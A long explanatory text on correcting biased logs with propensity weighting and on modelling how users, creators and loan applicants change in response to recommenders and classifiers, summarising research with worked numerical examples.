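Clipping limits these weights by setting a floor under the propensities. With a floor of 0.1, B's standard error falls from 0.036 to 0.021, but its estimate also falls, from 0.10 to 0.07. At this sample size, the total error is about the same with or without clipping. With ten times as much data, the unclipped standard error would be about 0.01, while the clipped estimate would still be 0.03 too low. Clipping is therefore most useful when data are scarce. Another option is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$, which usually makes the estimate more stable but adds a small bias.

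A doubly robust estimate starts from a model's prediction $\hat q(x,b)$ of each visitor's click rate and uses the weighted data only to correct it:

$$\hat V_{DR}(b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat q(x_i,b) + \frac{\mathbf{1}\{a_i=b\}}{p(b \mid x_i)}\bigl(c_i - \hat q(x_i,b)\bigr)\right]$$

Suppose the model predicts a 20% click rate on B for keen visitors, which matches the log, and 10% for casual ones, which is too high. The model alone would estimate B's overall click rate at 0.12. It predicts four clicks from the 40 casual showings, but the log records three. The missing click has a weight of 20, so correcting for it lowers the estimate to 0.10.

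The estimate is called doubly robust because it is right on average if either the model or the propensities are right. If both are wrong, the estimate can be wrong too. Here it reduces the standard error only from 0.036 to 0.035, because even a perfect model can't predict which individual visitors will click. The reduction is larger for outcomes that a model can predict closely.

### From surveys to recommenders and search

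Two 2016 papers from Cornell University brought this weighting to recommender training and to ranking. Schnabel and colleagues compared a recommendation to a medical treatment, since researchers see the outcome only for those who received it. They divided each rating's prediction error by the rating's propensity and trained an otherwise ordinary recommender using these weighted errors.

Schnabel and colleagues tested the weighting on data from Yahoo's music service, where 15,400 users had rated songs of their own choosing and 5,400 of them had also rated ten songs picked at random. On the random songs, weighting reduced the mean squared error from 1.89 to 0.99. In a smaller test with 290 people shopping for coats, it reduced the error from 1.20 to 1.09. The Yahoo result somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because the weighted model's propensities were estimated using 5% of the random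 ratings, which the unweighted model didn't have.

Joachims and colleagues applied the same idea to position bias. In their model, a user examines rank $r$ with probability $p_r$ and can click the result there only after examining it. Each click is weighted by $1/p_r$, so a click at a rank that half of users examine counts twice. Only clicks get weights, because a missing click could mean that the user never looked.

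Researchers tested propensity weighting on a live search engine for scientific articles. For seven days they swapped the top result with one at a random rank among the first 21. They estimated how quickly attention fell with rank by comparing how often users clicked on the same kind of result in its old and new positions. The lowest propensity, or chance that a user looks at a given rank, was about 0.12 times the top rank's, so a click there counts about eight times as much. They then trained a ranker on some 7,200 weighted clicks and tested it by mixing its results with another ranker's on the same page. It beat the hand-tuned production ranker on 87 queries, lost on 48 and tied on 83. Against a ranker trained on the same clicks without weights, it won on 95, lost on 60 and tied on 102.

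In their simulations, the unweighted ranker did better than the weighted one when clicks were few, but it barely improved with more clicks. The weighted ranker kept improving until it came close to a ranker trained on complete human judgements. Overestimating small propensities did little harm, but underestimating them could make the weighted ranker worse.

### Where usable propensities come from

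A system that always sends the 20 highest-scoring videos has no useful propensities, because each video's chance of appearing is either 1 or 0. Joachims and colleagues could work with a fixed ranking because the randomness came from users, who varied in how far down the page they looked. Correcting for items that never reach the page requires adding randomness to the system itself.

| Method | What engineers do | What it costs | Where it fails |
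|---|---|---|---|
| Random exploration | Make a known share of choices at random and log the probabilities | Some worse choices now | Rare items still get few showings |
| Randomised positions | Swap results for a small share of searches | Some good results appear lower down | It can't help with items missing from the page |
| Modelled propensities | Estimate from the log what made a showing likely | Nothing for users | Something outside the log influenced the choice |

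Random exploration gives the most trustworthy propensities because engineers set them. It can also have little effect on performance. In *JUBILEE* (2026), a simulated benchmark for debt collection, making 8% of decisions at random lowered the collector's expected score by 0.57% in one simulated world and 0.49% in another. *JUBILEE* has not measured the effect on cash collected, which may differ. Random decisions can also do more harm in lending, where they can leave someone with a debt they can't repay, than in music recommendation, where a random song wastes three minutes.

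The random choices can favor some cases over others. Insurers usually investigate the claims that look most suspicious, and *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that they can learn the wrong signs of fraud this way. It proposes picking claims at random with probabilities in proportion to predicted fraud, so suspicious claims still get most of the attention. In simulations, this method learned the correct signs over time, though there is no proof yet that it always does.

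Modelled propensities are the usual choice for correcting old logs. The eBay paper *Position Bias Estimation for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank in eCommerce Search* (2018) reports that models trained with estimated position weights beat an uncorrected model on offline measures. Exposure bias is harder to correct than position bias, and the survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) calls checking propensities for it an open problem. Checking them is difficult because logs omit influences such as a friend's tip, which can make someone both watch a film and like it.

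### When one decision never happens

A lender with a strict cut-off never lends to anyone below it, so refused applicants have a propensity of zero and weighting cannot make up for their missing outcomes. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections often fail on selective labels for reasons like this, even when the data record everything that influenced the decision.

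Valdrighi and colleagues simulated lending with 400 rounds of retraining and found that a doubly robust method diverged, probably because the cut-off left no overlap between accepted and rejected applicants. A method that reused data from earlier rounds did almost exactly as badly as training on accepted applicants alone.

Lenders have long used "reject inference", which guesses the outcomes of refused applicants by extrapolating from accepted ones. A more cautious approach is to calculate a range of possible outcomes. If applicants at the cut-off repay 60% of the time, and the repayment rate changes by at most 15 percentage points for each unit of credit score, then applicants two units below the cut-off repay between 30% and 90% of the time. Valdrighi and colleagues train a model against the worst case within such ranges. In their simulation, this came closer than any other method tested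 to a model trained on every applicant's outcome. But the limit on how much the repayment rate changes per unit was an input, and it can't be estimated from accepted applicants alone. Valdrighi and colleagues suggest estimating it by accepting a few applicants at random.

Sometimes an organisation already has something close to this randomness. One loan officer may refuse an applicant whom a colleague would have accepted, and *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses such differences to recover missing outcomes. The comparison is valid only if strict and lenient officers see similar applicants. If judges or loan officers notice things that the data don't record, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers a range instead of a single estimate.

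### Signs of failure, and how researchers test

Checking whether the weights on showings of B add up to about the total number of showings of all items catches many of these problems. In the keen-and-casual example, the weights add up to 60 / 0.30 = 200 for keen visitors and 40 / 0.05 = 800 for casual visitors, which matches the total of 1,000 showings. If the system had never shown B to casual visitors, the weights would have added up to only 200, and B's estimate would have dropped to 0.04 because the formula counts those visitors as if they had never clicked.

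Extremely large weights lower the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For B it is 60, so its 100 showings give about as much information as 60 equally weighted ones. If the effective sample size is a tiny fraction of the number of logged showings, a few people largely determine the estimate.

Offline gains can also vanish when the system goes live. If engineers use the same wrong propensities for training and testing, the test will miss the resulting errors. The candidate they select is also likely to have scored well partly by chance. If they compare 20 equally good rankers, each measured with an independent standard error of 0.04, the winner will on average look about 0.07 better than it is. Testing the winner on a small set of randomly chosen showings, kept out of both training and selection, guards against both problems.

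Live tests are the next check, but they are uncommon and have their own difficulties when the versions being compared share training data. Of the 24 studies in the review by Stoecker and colleagues, 14 used only simulation, seven used only live tests and three used both. Five of the 24 reweighted data, and only two of those ran live tests, one on video recommendations in 2019 and one on news in 2022. The most recent live tests in the review, from 2024, used other remedies.

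Seven of the ten studies with live tests measured only performance, such as clicks or watch time. A correction can raise clicks without reducing bias in the data, or reduce bias but lose clicks, so these seven studies can't show whether the correction worked. Stoecker and colleagues also cite simulations in which remedies worked at first but failed over many rounds of retraining.

Even a perfect correction only describes how people reacted at the time. Pagan and colleagues distinguish five feedback loops. Weighting corrects for the model loop, in which decisions determine which cases enter the data, but not for the individual loop, in which decisions change people. Suppose the two-topic app shows A at random in 5% of rounds and B in the rest. Over 50 rounds, weighting puts A's click rate at about 0.52 on average, below B's 0.55. If the app showed A every time, A's click rate would average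 0.82. The 0.52 estimate is right for a user who has seen A once or twice, but the log contains no one who has seen it 20 times.

In principle, an analyst could weight whole sequences of showings instead of single ones. But the propensities multiply, so if the probability of showing A is 0.05 each time, ten showings of A in a row would have a probability of $0.05^{10}$, about one in ten trillion. No log is long enough to contain that sequence by chance, so the analyst needs a model of how people change.

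## Estimating how users change in response

In terms of a Markov decision process, a model of how people change needs two rules, one for how a user's state $x_t$ moves after the system shows item $a_t$ and one for the behaviour $y_t$ that reaches the log:

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, a_t) \qquad y_t = g(x_t, a_t)$$

When the state is a set of interests, $f$ is the user's preference dynamics. The models below assume a form for $f$ and derive its consequences, but none estimates it from a live platform's log. Exposure increases interest in some models and reduces it in others. Badly served users may also leave, and attentive ones may try to train the system.

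### Interest that grows with exposure

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, simulate a very simple rule. A user's interest in an item is a number $\mu$, and the chance of a click is $1/(1+e^{-\mu})$, so zero means even odds. Each showing moves interest by a fixed step $\delta$:

$$\mu_{t+1} = \begin{cases}\mu_t + \delta & \text{if the user clicks}\\ \mu_t - \delta & \text{if not}\end{cases}$$

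If $\delta$ is 0.01, someone whose interest starts at 0.5 clicks 62% of the time at first. Clicks outnumber non-clicks, so interest tends to rise, and after about 430 showings the click rate is around 95%. If interest starts at zero, it could rise or fall, and chance alone can make one of two identical users a fan while the other ends up never clicking.

Jiang and colleagues call a loop degenerate if a user's interest ends up arbitrarily far from where it began. In strong degeneracy it stays away, while in weak degeneracy it may return between ever larger excursions. A loop is weakly degenerate if interest always has some chance of rising when it is above a certain level and some chance of falling when it is below that level. It is strongly degenerate if, in addition, the steps are bounded and the average step has at least some fixed size, upward when interest is very high and downward when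 it is very low.

The weak condition is too mild to be alarming. If $\delta$ is −0.005, each click slightly lowers interest, and interest stays within about 0.2 of zero for longer than any platform will exist, yet the loop still counts as weakly degenerate. Jiang and colleagues draw $\delta$ at random between −0.01 and 0.01 in their simulation and state that interest in every item goes to infinity. By their own stronger condition, that should hold only for the half of the items with a positive $\delta$.

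Their more useful contribution is to separate two effects that people often confuse. They define an echo chamber as a change in a user's interest under repeated exposure, and study it by fixing the item so that the recommender has no choices to make. They define a filter bubble as the narrowing of what the system selects. To see how the two interact, they simulated five recommenders, each showing 5 of 100 items at every step for 5,000 steps. Interests moved fastest under a recommender that knew each item's $\delta$ and showed the items with the largest values. They moved more slowly under one that knew the user's current interests exactly, more slowly still under two bandit algorithms that had to learn those interests, and slowest under one that chose at random. In this model, how the user's interests respond to exposure determines whether they drift without limit, and the recommender affects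 only how fast.

Adding randomness is an unreliable way to slow the drift in users' interests. When the recommender knew users' current interests, a little noise sped up the drift by leading it to items that shifted those interests more with each showing, but more noise slowed the drift again. Jiang and colleagues have more confidence in adding new items. With 100 items and 25,000 showings, some item must appear at least 250 times, whereas a steadily growing catalogue lets the system retire each item after a few showings. This works if users' interests attach to individual items, but it may not work if they attach to topics, because even a million new videos a day may not add a new topic.

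### Showing only the best match

Items resemble each other, and a user who warms to one jazz record will probably warm to the next. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, allow for this by representing the user and each item as arrows of length 1, $p$ and $q$, in a space of features. The user's affinity for an item is the inner product $p^{\top}q$. It is 1 when the arrows line up, 0 at right angles and negative beyond that. After each recommendation,

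$$p_{t+1} \propto p_t + \eta\,(p_t^{\top} q_t)\,q_t$$

where $\propto$ means that the result is rescaled to length 1, and $\eta$ sets how impressionable the user is. An item the user likes pulls the user's taste towards it, and one the user dislikes pushes it away.

If the system keeps showing the same item, the tangent of the angle between user and item shrinks by a factor of $1+\eta$ each time. With $\eta = 0.1$ and a starting affinity of 0.3, affinity is 0.63 after 10 showings, 0.90 after 20 and 0.98 after 30. A user who starts with a negative affinity ends up with the lowest possible affinity.

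A recommender needs little information about such users' initial preferences to get high engagement from them. Over 1,000 showings, the item with a starting affinity of 0.3 has an average affinity of about 0.992, compared with 0.999 for one that starts at 0.9. High engagement at the end of the year is therefore poor evidence that the recommender's estimates of users' preferences were accurate at the start.

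When a recommender chooses the best match for each person, everyone drifts towards the nearest item, and people whose tastes differed slightly become identical. Dean and Morgenstern call this mode collapse. It differs from polarisation because the population may still be spread over many items, with variety lost only among the people around each item.

They also show how to leave tastes roughly where they were. If a user's taste lies midway between two items, 30 degrees from each, showing only one of them turns the taste by 30 degrees. Choosing between them at random with equal probability keeps the taste near its starting point, provided that $\eta$, the influence of each recommendation, shrinks each time; if it stays constant, the taste keeps jittering. Affinity stays at about 0.87 under random choice but climbs towards 1 when only one item is shown, so a system judged on engagement does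 better by changing the user's taste. The method also requires knowing the user's original taste, as does any penalty for changing it.

### Preference amplification and a test at Facebook

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, study a user who drifts while the system is still learning. The system gives an item the usual inner-product score $s$ and predicts that the user will like it with probability $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. The true probability is more extreme:

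$$\pi = \sigma(s) + \gamma\,\alpha(s)\,r(s) \qquad r(s) = 2.33\,s\,e^{-s^2}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the user's susceptibility, between 0 and 1, and the factor $\alpha(s)$ keeps the result a valid probability. The drift $r(s)$ is largest for moderate scores and shrinks for firm opinions.

With $\gamma = 0.5$ and a score of 0.5, the system predicts that the user will like the item 62% of the time, but the user likes it 79% of the time. The system then raises its score to match. At a score of 1, the predicted rate is 73% and the actual rate is 85%, and at a score of 2 they are 88.1% and 88.6%. The predicted rate gets closer to the actual rate but never reaches it. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, if the items vary in every feature, the user and system can stop changing only where every score is zero, and that from any other starting point they move further from that state at every update, which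 the paper calls preference amplification.

In one set of simulations, users with an initial leaning towards a rare type of problematic item saw more and more of it, even when it made up only one item in 1,000. Ordinary items that resembled the rare type led users to it.

The proof depends heavily on how the model defines taste. In the model, a user's chance of liking an item depends on the system's score for it, even if the user has never seen the item, and is always somewhat more extreme than the system's prediction. A user with strong, unchanging tastes would produce much the same log if the system learned those tastes slowly.

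Kalimeris and colleagues also ran a three-week experiment on Facebook's video recommender. A classifier flagged videos with borderline nudity, which broke no rules. The treatment and control groups each had 37,000 users for whom such videos had averaged over 25% of what they saw for a week. For the treatment group, the system multiplied the scores of these videos by 0.1. Both groups saw about the same amount of this material at first, and then the treatment group saw progressively less. That group's likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%.

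The experiment is good evidence that demoting the videos did not reduce engagement over three weeks, but weak evidence about users' tastes. The gap in exposure may have widened because users lost interest, or because the system recorded fewer reactions to such videos and lowered its estimates. Kalimeris and colleagues take the extra interactions as a sign that the earlier feed had been a bad experience, but they did not ask users whether it was.

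### Interest that wears off

When $\delta$ is negative, the rule of Jiang and colleagues becomes a crude model of satiation, in which repetition reduces interest. Samsun Knight of the University of Toronto has built a fuller model, which Dolan (2026) describes in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests*. In Knight's model, people need some exposure to a style before they can enjoy it, but too much exposure makes them sick of it.

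The following equations are a simple illustration of the idea, not Knight's own. Familiarity $f$ with a style fades by a tenth each round and goes up by 1 when the system shows the style. Enjoyment $v$ is 0.3 for an unknown style, peaks at 0.7 when $f = 5$, and is back at 0.3 when $f = 10$:

$$f_{t+1} = 0.9 f_t + a_t \qquad v_t = 0.3 + 0.016\,f_t\,(10 - f_t)$$

Suppose the user already knows style A well ($f = 5$) and has never encountered style B. A myopic system that predicts enjoyment perfectly shows A, which scores 0.7 against B's 0.3. As the system keeps showing A, enjoyment falls to 0.53 after 10 rounds and 0.39 after 20. It approaches 0.3 but never reaches it, so the system never shows B. The user eventually loses more than half of the initial enjoyment, even though every prediction was correct.

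Alternating the two styles would settle at about 0.7 per round. It does worse than showing A alone at first, while the user gets used to B, and its running total moves ahead only in the 13th round. A 12-round test would therefore favour A alone.

Knight's model has two such curators. One accounts for familiarity but plans only for the short term, as here. The other mistakes familiarity for quality. It treats the high engagement that its own recommendations produced as evidence that the items are good, and its rate of exploring new material eventually falls to zero. It can also end up "straddling", showing a good item until the user tires of it and a poor one just often enough to confirm that it is poor, without ever learning that a rest would restore the good item's appeal.

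In Knight's simulations, moderate prediction errors left users better off because the mistakes gave them breaks from their favourites and introduced them to new styles. In simulations by Jiang and colleagues, however, a little noise sped up the drift. Whether an engineer should add randomness therefore depends on which user model is more accurate, and neither study can settle that. Knight's results come from proofs and 1,000 simulated trials with no human participants. Dolan reports that tastes in art may take 10 or 20 years to evolve, while platforms usually test recommendations over weeks or months.

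### Users who leave

A system can also change its users by driving some of them away. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, study a system that retrains each round to minimise average loss, meaning average prediction error. The number of users in group $k$ follows

$$n_k(t+1) = n_k(t)\,\nu(L_k(t)) + b_k$$

where $L_k$ is the group's average loss, $b_k$ is the number of newcomers, and the retention function $\nu$ gives the share of users who stay, which falls as loss rises.

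One of their examples has two groups of users. The right answer is 1 for everyone in the first group and −1 for everyone in the second, but the system must give all users the same number. It minimizes squared error, so it gives the average of the right answers. When the groups are equal in size, that average is 0 and everyone's loss is 1. If the retention rate is $e^{-L}$, where $L$ is the loss, 37% of each group stays. If the first group then reaches 52% of users by chance, the answer moves to 0.04, and retention becomes 39.8% for the first group and 33.9% for the second. If newcomers keep arriving in equal numbers from both groups, the imbalance grows by about a tenth in the next round and grows again in the round after that.

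By the time the first group makes up 90% of users, its loss is 0.04 and the other group's is 3.24. Average loss has fallen from 1 to 0.36, so a dashboard that tracks the average would show steady improvement.

The equal split would be stable if users were less patient. If retention were $e^{-2L}$, only 14% of users would stay each round, so evenly divided newcomers would make up most of the users and a 52% share would drift back to half. The outcome depends on the newcomers, as it did in the toy recommender of Pagan and colleagues.

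Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated a classifier that started out accurate for two groups of equal size. Random fluctuations gave one group slightly more data, and in most runs the classifier rapidly lost accuracy on the other group after about 300 rounds. That group never empties, because 1,000 new users join it every round. At a 50% error rate it would level off at about 2,000 users, while a group with no errors would grow by 1,000 users a round. An analyst who tracks only the number of users in the group might see nothing wrong, even though its share of the training data is close to zero.

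Their remedy gives more weight to the people the system serves worst, without needing to know who belongs to which group. Training ignores losses below a threshold $h$ and squares the excess above it, minimising the average of $\max(\ell - h, 0)^2$. In the classifier simulation, this kept accuracy for the worse-off group at about 80%. The method's weakness is that it cannot distinguish a batch of corrupted records from a badly served minority.

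Hashimoto and colleagues built autocomplete systems to estimate a retention function from people's responses. They used tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, mixed in different proportions. Crowd workers retyped tweets in one dialect or the other with a system's help, rated their satisfaction and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers fed the 1,000 responses into their equation. In the resulting simulation, the remedy raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and its retention from 0.70 to 0.85, with a slight loss for the majority. The study did not observe whether anyone stayed or left. The workers were also assigned a dialect to type, so their answers may differ from those of people who write that way.

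### Users who steer their feed

So far, a click has been a sign of interest. It can also be an instruction. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, contrast a naive user, who responds to item $z_t$ with whatever behaviour $b_t$ is most enjoyable now, with a strategic one who chooses behaviour to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} U(z_t, b_t)\right]$$

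given a belief about how the algorithm picks later items. The belief may be wrong. With $T = 1$ the two users behave alike.

Suppose a user values a cat video at 1 but expects that watching it will fill the next ten places with cat videos worth 0.4 each, instead of a mix of videos worth 0.6 each. The user would lose 0.2 in each of the ten places, or 2 in total, which is more than the 1 they would gain, so they skip a video they would have enjoyed. If they expected only three more cat videos, they would lose 0.6 and would watch.

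Cen and colleagues built a music player to test whether people do this. They recruited 750 participants and analysed data from 657. Each participant listened to randomly chosen songs in two five-minute sessions. Half expected personalised recommendations at the end, and the others believed the study was about the general public's taste. Before the second session, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and told the rest neither. Participants told about likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much as those told about listening time. Expecting recommendations also changed participants' behaviour on almost all measures.

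Because the songs were random, differences in the feed can't explain these results. Participants may have been trying to please the researchers, although Cen and colleagues argue that this was not the main cause. The effect of the information also did not differ significantly between people who expected recommendations and people who did not, even though a purely strategic user would react to it only if there were recommendations to gain. Cen and colleagues suggest that people who plan ahead on real platforms may do so out of habit, which is plausible but hard to distinguish from compliance with the researchers.

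In a survey afterwards, nearly half of respondents reported steering their recommendations in daily life. Some ignored things they liked to avoid being flooded with similar ones, and some used private browsing or kept separate accounts for different moods. A platform's log can therefore understate a taste or split it between accounts. If a rumour spreads that likes matter more than before, the number of likes may also nearly double overnight without anyone enjoying anything more.

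Users' own reports have limits too, because a narrow feed affects what people know. In an experiment with 346 participants, Bahg and Turner found that people who studied material selected by an algorithm learned less but still felt sure of what they had learned. A user who is confident they have seen the full range of a subject may not know what the system left out.

### A changed taste or a better-learned one

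As in the cycling example, a single user's click rate can rise because the user's tastes changed or because the system got better at choosing what to show. Someone whose click rate on jazz rises from 20% to 40% may have come to love jazz. Or they may always have clicked on half of the piano trios and a tenth of the big bands they were shown, while the system went from showing one trio for every three big bands to showing three trios for every big band.

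This is an identification problem, meaning that different explanations predict the same data, so collecting more of the same data doesn't help. Here the analyst could split the log into trios and big bands and check whether either rate had changed. But the system may have learned a distinction that the log doesn't label, such as a preference for slow pieces late at night. Jiang and colleagues cite a MovieLens study in which both the films recommended and the films people engaged with became less diverse over time. Narrowing tastes would produce this result, but so would a system that got better at learning tastes that were already narrow.

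Dean and Morgenstern prove that observed affinities can determine a user's original taste, at least among nearby possibilities, even though every recommendation changes the user's taste. The recommended items must together span the feature space. The result also assumes exact measurements and a known update rule, which limits its use because in practice the update rule is what the analyst is trying to find. Dean and Morgenstern leave estimating unknown dynamics to future work.

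Evidence of users' initial preferences also fades over time. In their model with $\eta = 0.1$, two users who start with affinities of 0.3 and 0.9 for the same item reach 0.98 and almost exactly 1 after 30 showings. A log that starts after those showings contains almost no evidence of the initial difference.

### Data that separate the explanations

The most direct solution is to randomise exposure and then measure everyone in the same way. An app could give a random half of its users extra jazz for eight weeks, then show every user one piece drawn at random from a fixed pool of jazz. Suppose both halves would have clicked on such a piece 10% of the time at the start, and afterwards 14% of those given extra jazz click, compared with 11% of the rest. Of the four-point rise in the first group, outside causes account for one point and the extra exposure for three. Better matching can't explain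 the difference between the groups, because the app didn't use anything it had learned about users to choose the final piece.

Estimating small effects precisely requires large groups. With 1,000 users in each half, the 95% interval for the three-point difference runs from about 0 to 6 points, and with 10,000 it runs from about 2 to 4.

A test on the last day of the extra jazz may catch people who are temporarily sick of it, so it is worth repeating the test some weeks later with a fresh random sample from each half. The count must still include users who leave, or a change in the mix of users will be mistaken for a change in taste.

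Researchers can use surveys to reach people who have left and to ask directly about enjoyment, which clicks measure badly for satiated or strategic users. Surveys work best when researchers question both groups in a randomised experiment, since few people can say what they would have liked under a different feed. People who answer may differ from those who don't.

Behaviour off the platform, such as buying concert tickets or searching for musicians elsewhere, shows whether a change in users carries over to places where the recommender does not select what they see and they have no reason to try to influence it. Studies of political attitudes often question people outside the feed for a similar reason. Data on off-platform behaviour are hard to obtain with consent, and they may miss real changes that last only while the app is open.

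### Signs of a wrong user model

Each kind of response leaves a characteristic error in a model that omits it.

| What the model omits | What the errors look like | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement | Predictions are too low for topics the user has seen often | Compare errors by number of randomised past showings |
| Satiation | Predictions are too high after a run of similar items and recover after a break | Rest a topic for a random group of users |
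| Departure | Average error falls, but newcomers' error does not | Follow everyone who joined in the same month, including those who left |
| Strategy | Use of the like button jumps when beliefs about the algorithm change | Vary the explanation and keep the items the same |

A wrong model can still fit the existing log well. In the satiation example, enjoyment rises with familiarity until $f = 5$. If no user in the log has gone past that point, a model in which interest always grows with familiarity will fit about as well as the true one. A recommender using that model will then favour more of the same style just as enjoyment begins to fall.

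An analyst can test whether a model of user change holds at heavier exposure by randomly assigning groups to light, medium and heavy exposure, fitting the model to the light and medium groups, and recording its prediction for the heavy group before looking at the result. If the prediction fails, the model can't be relied on to predict the effects of any ranker that would expose users that heavily.

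## Estimating how creators, sellers and people being scored respond

A recommender can only choose among the videos and products that people offer, and creators and sellers change what they offer once they learn what the system rewards. Loan applicants likewise change the applications that a lender has to score, which changes what the inputs mean. For example, a healthy savings balance, once a sign of careful habits, may come to show only that the applicant has read a guide to getting loans.

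### Applicants who know the rule

Pupils do better at school if their parents own many books. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, point out that a school that selected pupils on this basis would soon hear from families with an attic full of unread ones. They model the problem as a game with two moves. The institution first publishes a classifier $f$, which equals 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. A person with features $x$ then switches to the features $y$ that maximise

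$$f(y) - c(x,y)$$

where $c(x,y)$ is the cost of the change. Getting accepted instead of rejected is worth 2 on this scale. The best response for a rejected person is therefore to make the cheapest change that leads to acceptance if it costs less than 2, and otherwise to do nothing. The institution's payoff is the share of people it classifies correctly according to their original features.

Suppose a loan is worth £300 to an applicant and each extra point of credit score costs £20 in effort and fees. Applicants will then raise their scores by up to 15 points to get the loan. The lender has 1,000 applicants, with original scores spread evenly from 550 to 650, and wants to accept the 500 whose original scores are at least 600. If it publishes a cut-off of 600, everyone who started above 585 gets in, and it makes 150 loans it did not want to make. A cut-off of 615 selects the right 500 people,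 but the 150 who started between 600 and 615 now have to spend an average of £150 each to reach it, only because other applicants would game a lower cut-off.

Hardt and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm can find a nearly optimal rule of this kind when the cost of a change is the difference between a number computed from the new features and a number computed from the old ones. For arbitrary costs, they show that finding a nearly optimal classifier is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every large problem. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that it is also computationally hard to find a classifier that is merely better than those close to it.

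The cost of raising a score also differs between people. If half of the applicants pay only £10 a point, perhaps because relatives can temporarily deposit money in their accounts, they can raise their scores by 30 points. With a cut-off of 615, the lender wrongly accepts 75 of them. With a cut-off of 630, it makes no mistakes about them but refuses 75 good applicants from the other half. Every cut-off in between also produces 75 errors, so the lender's choice only changes how the errors are divided between the two groups.

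Keeping the rule secret is a common defence, but Hardt and colleagues consider it fragile because rules leak and outsiders can infer them from decisions. They tested their approach on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. It beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the assumed costs of gaming were somewhat wrong. However, the researchers calculated how spammers would respond instead of observing it, and they call the cost figures they used "rather arbitrary".

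### Gaming and improvement

Gaming changes a feature without changing the outcome the feature is supposed to predict, while improvement changes both. A seller who buys fake reviews is gaming a marketplace's ranking, and one who starts delivering on time is improving, but both may end up with the same star rating.

In Hardt and colleagues' model, every change counts as gaming because accuracy is measured against people's original features. Suppose instead that the 150 applicants reached 600 by paying off credit card debt, and became as reliable as anyone else with that score. The cut-off of 600 would then produce 650 good loans, and raising it to 615 would lose 150 of them.

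Scores look the same whether applicants are gaming the score or have become more likely to repay. In both cases, few applicants are left between 585 and 600, and many score just above the cut-off of 600. This bunching is good evidence that people are responding to the cut-off, but an analyst needs repayment data to tell whether they are gaming or improving. Suppose 50 applicants used to score between 600 and 605, and 90% of them repaid. Now 200 applicants score in that band. If the 150 newcomers are gaming and still repay at their old rate of 86%, the rate for the whole band falls to 87%. If they have improved and now repay at 90%, the band's rate stays the same.

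A sample of 200 applicants could easily miss a three-point gap, because the standard error is about 2.4 points. Detecting the gap reliably would take about 1,000 applicants in the band. A recession could also lower the repayment rate, so the analyst should check whether it fell among applicants with scores of 640 or more, who had no reason to change anything.

### Loans that change the next credit score

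The lender's own decision can change applicants as well. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, ask what happens to a disadvantaged group's credit scores after a bank adopts a fairness rule. In their simulations, a borrower who repays gains 75 points and one who defaults loses 150. If a person with score $x$ repays with probability $\rho(x)$, the expected change from a loan is

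$$\Delta(x) = 75\,\rho(x) - 150\,(1-\rho(x))$$

which is positive when $\rho$ is above two-thirds. The change in the group's mean score is

$$\Delta\mu = \sum_x \pi(x)\,\tau(x)\,\Delta(x)$$

where $\pi(x)$ is the share of the group with score $x$ and $\tau(x)$ is the fraction of those people who get a loan. There are three regimes: improvement if $\Delta\mu$ is positive, stagnation if it is zero, and decline, or "active harm", if it is negative. Liu and colleagues also speak of relative harm when the group does worse than it would under a bank that simply maximised profit.

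In one example, group A has five tiers of equal size, whose members repay with probabilities of 95%, 75%, 50%, 30% and 10%. The bank lends to the most reliable tier first.

| Share of group A that gets loans | Change in A's mean score |
|---|---|
| 20% | +12.75 |
| 40% | +16.5 |
| 60% | +9 |
| 80% | −7.5 |
| 100% | −33 |

Stagnation occurs at about 71%. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repayment makes money only on borrowers with a repayment probability above 80%. Without constraints, it lends to 20% of group A. This helps the group somewhat but excludes the second tier, whose members would also gain on average.

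Suppose the bank also lends to a group B, in which 80% of members repay with probability 95% and the rest with probability 50%, and that it must lend to the same share of each group (a rule known as demographic parity). The most profitable shared rate rises as A gets smaller, because the bank then has to make fewer bad loans in A to keep lending to B. If A makes up 40% of all applicants, the bank lends to 40% of each group, the best possible result for A. If A makes up 30%, the rate is 60%, and A gains less than it would have without the rule. If A makes up 20%, the rate is 80% and A's scores fall.

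Another rule, equal opportunity, requires the bank to lend to the same fraction of the people who would repay in each group. When A makes up 20% of applicants, the bank lends to 60% of A under this rule, and A gains 9 points instead of losing points. That fits one of Liu and colleagues' general results, although they also found cases in which equal opportunity does harm and equal lending rates do not.

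"Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" applied its lending model to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. Requiring equal lending rates across groups lowered the mean score of Black borrowers when the bank's loss on a default was four times its profit on a repayment, but not when it was ten times. Equal opportunity, which requires equal lending rates only among people who would repay, did not lower the mean score in either case. The scores and repayment rates were real, but the 75-point gain for a repayment and the 150-point loss for a default were assumptions, and nobody observed a bank adopting either rule. The model also covers only one round of lending and assumes that a refusal has no effect on the applicant. If the bank underestimates a group's scores, it lends that group too little when no fairness rule applies, so fairness rules help in more cases.

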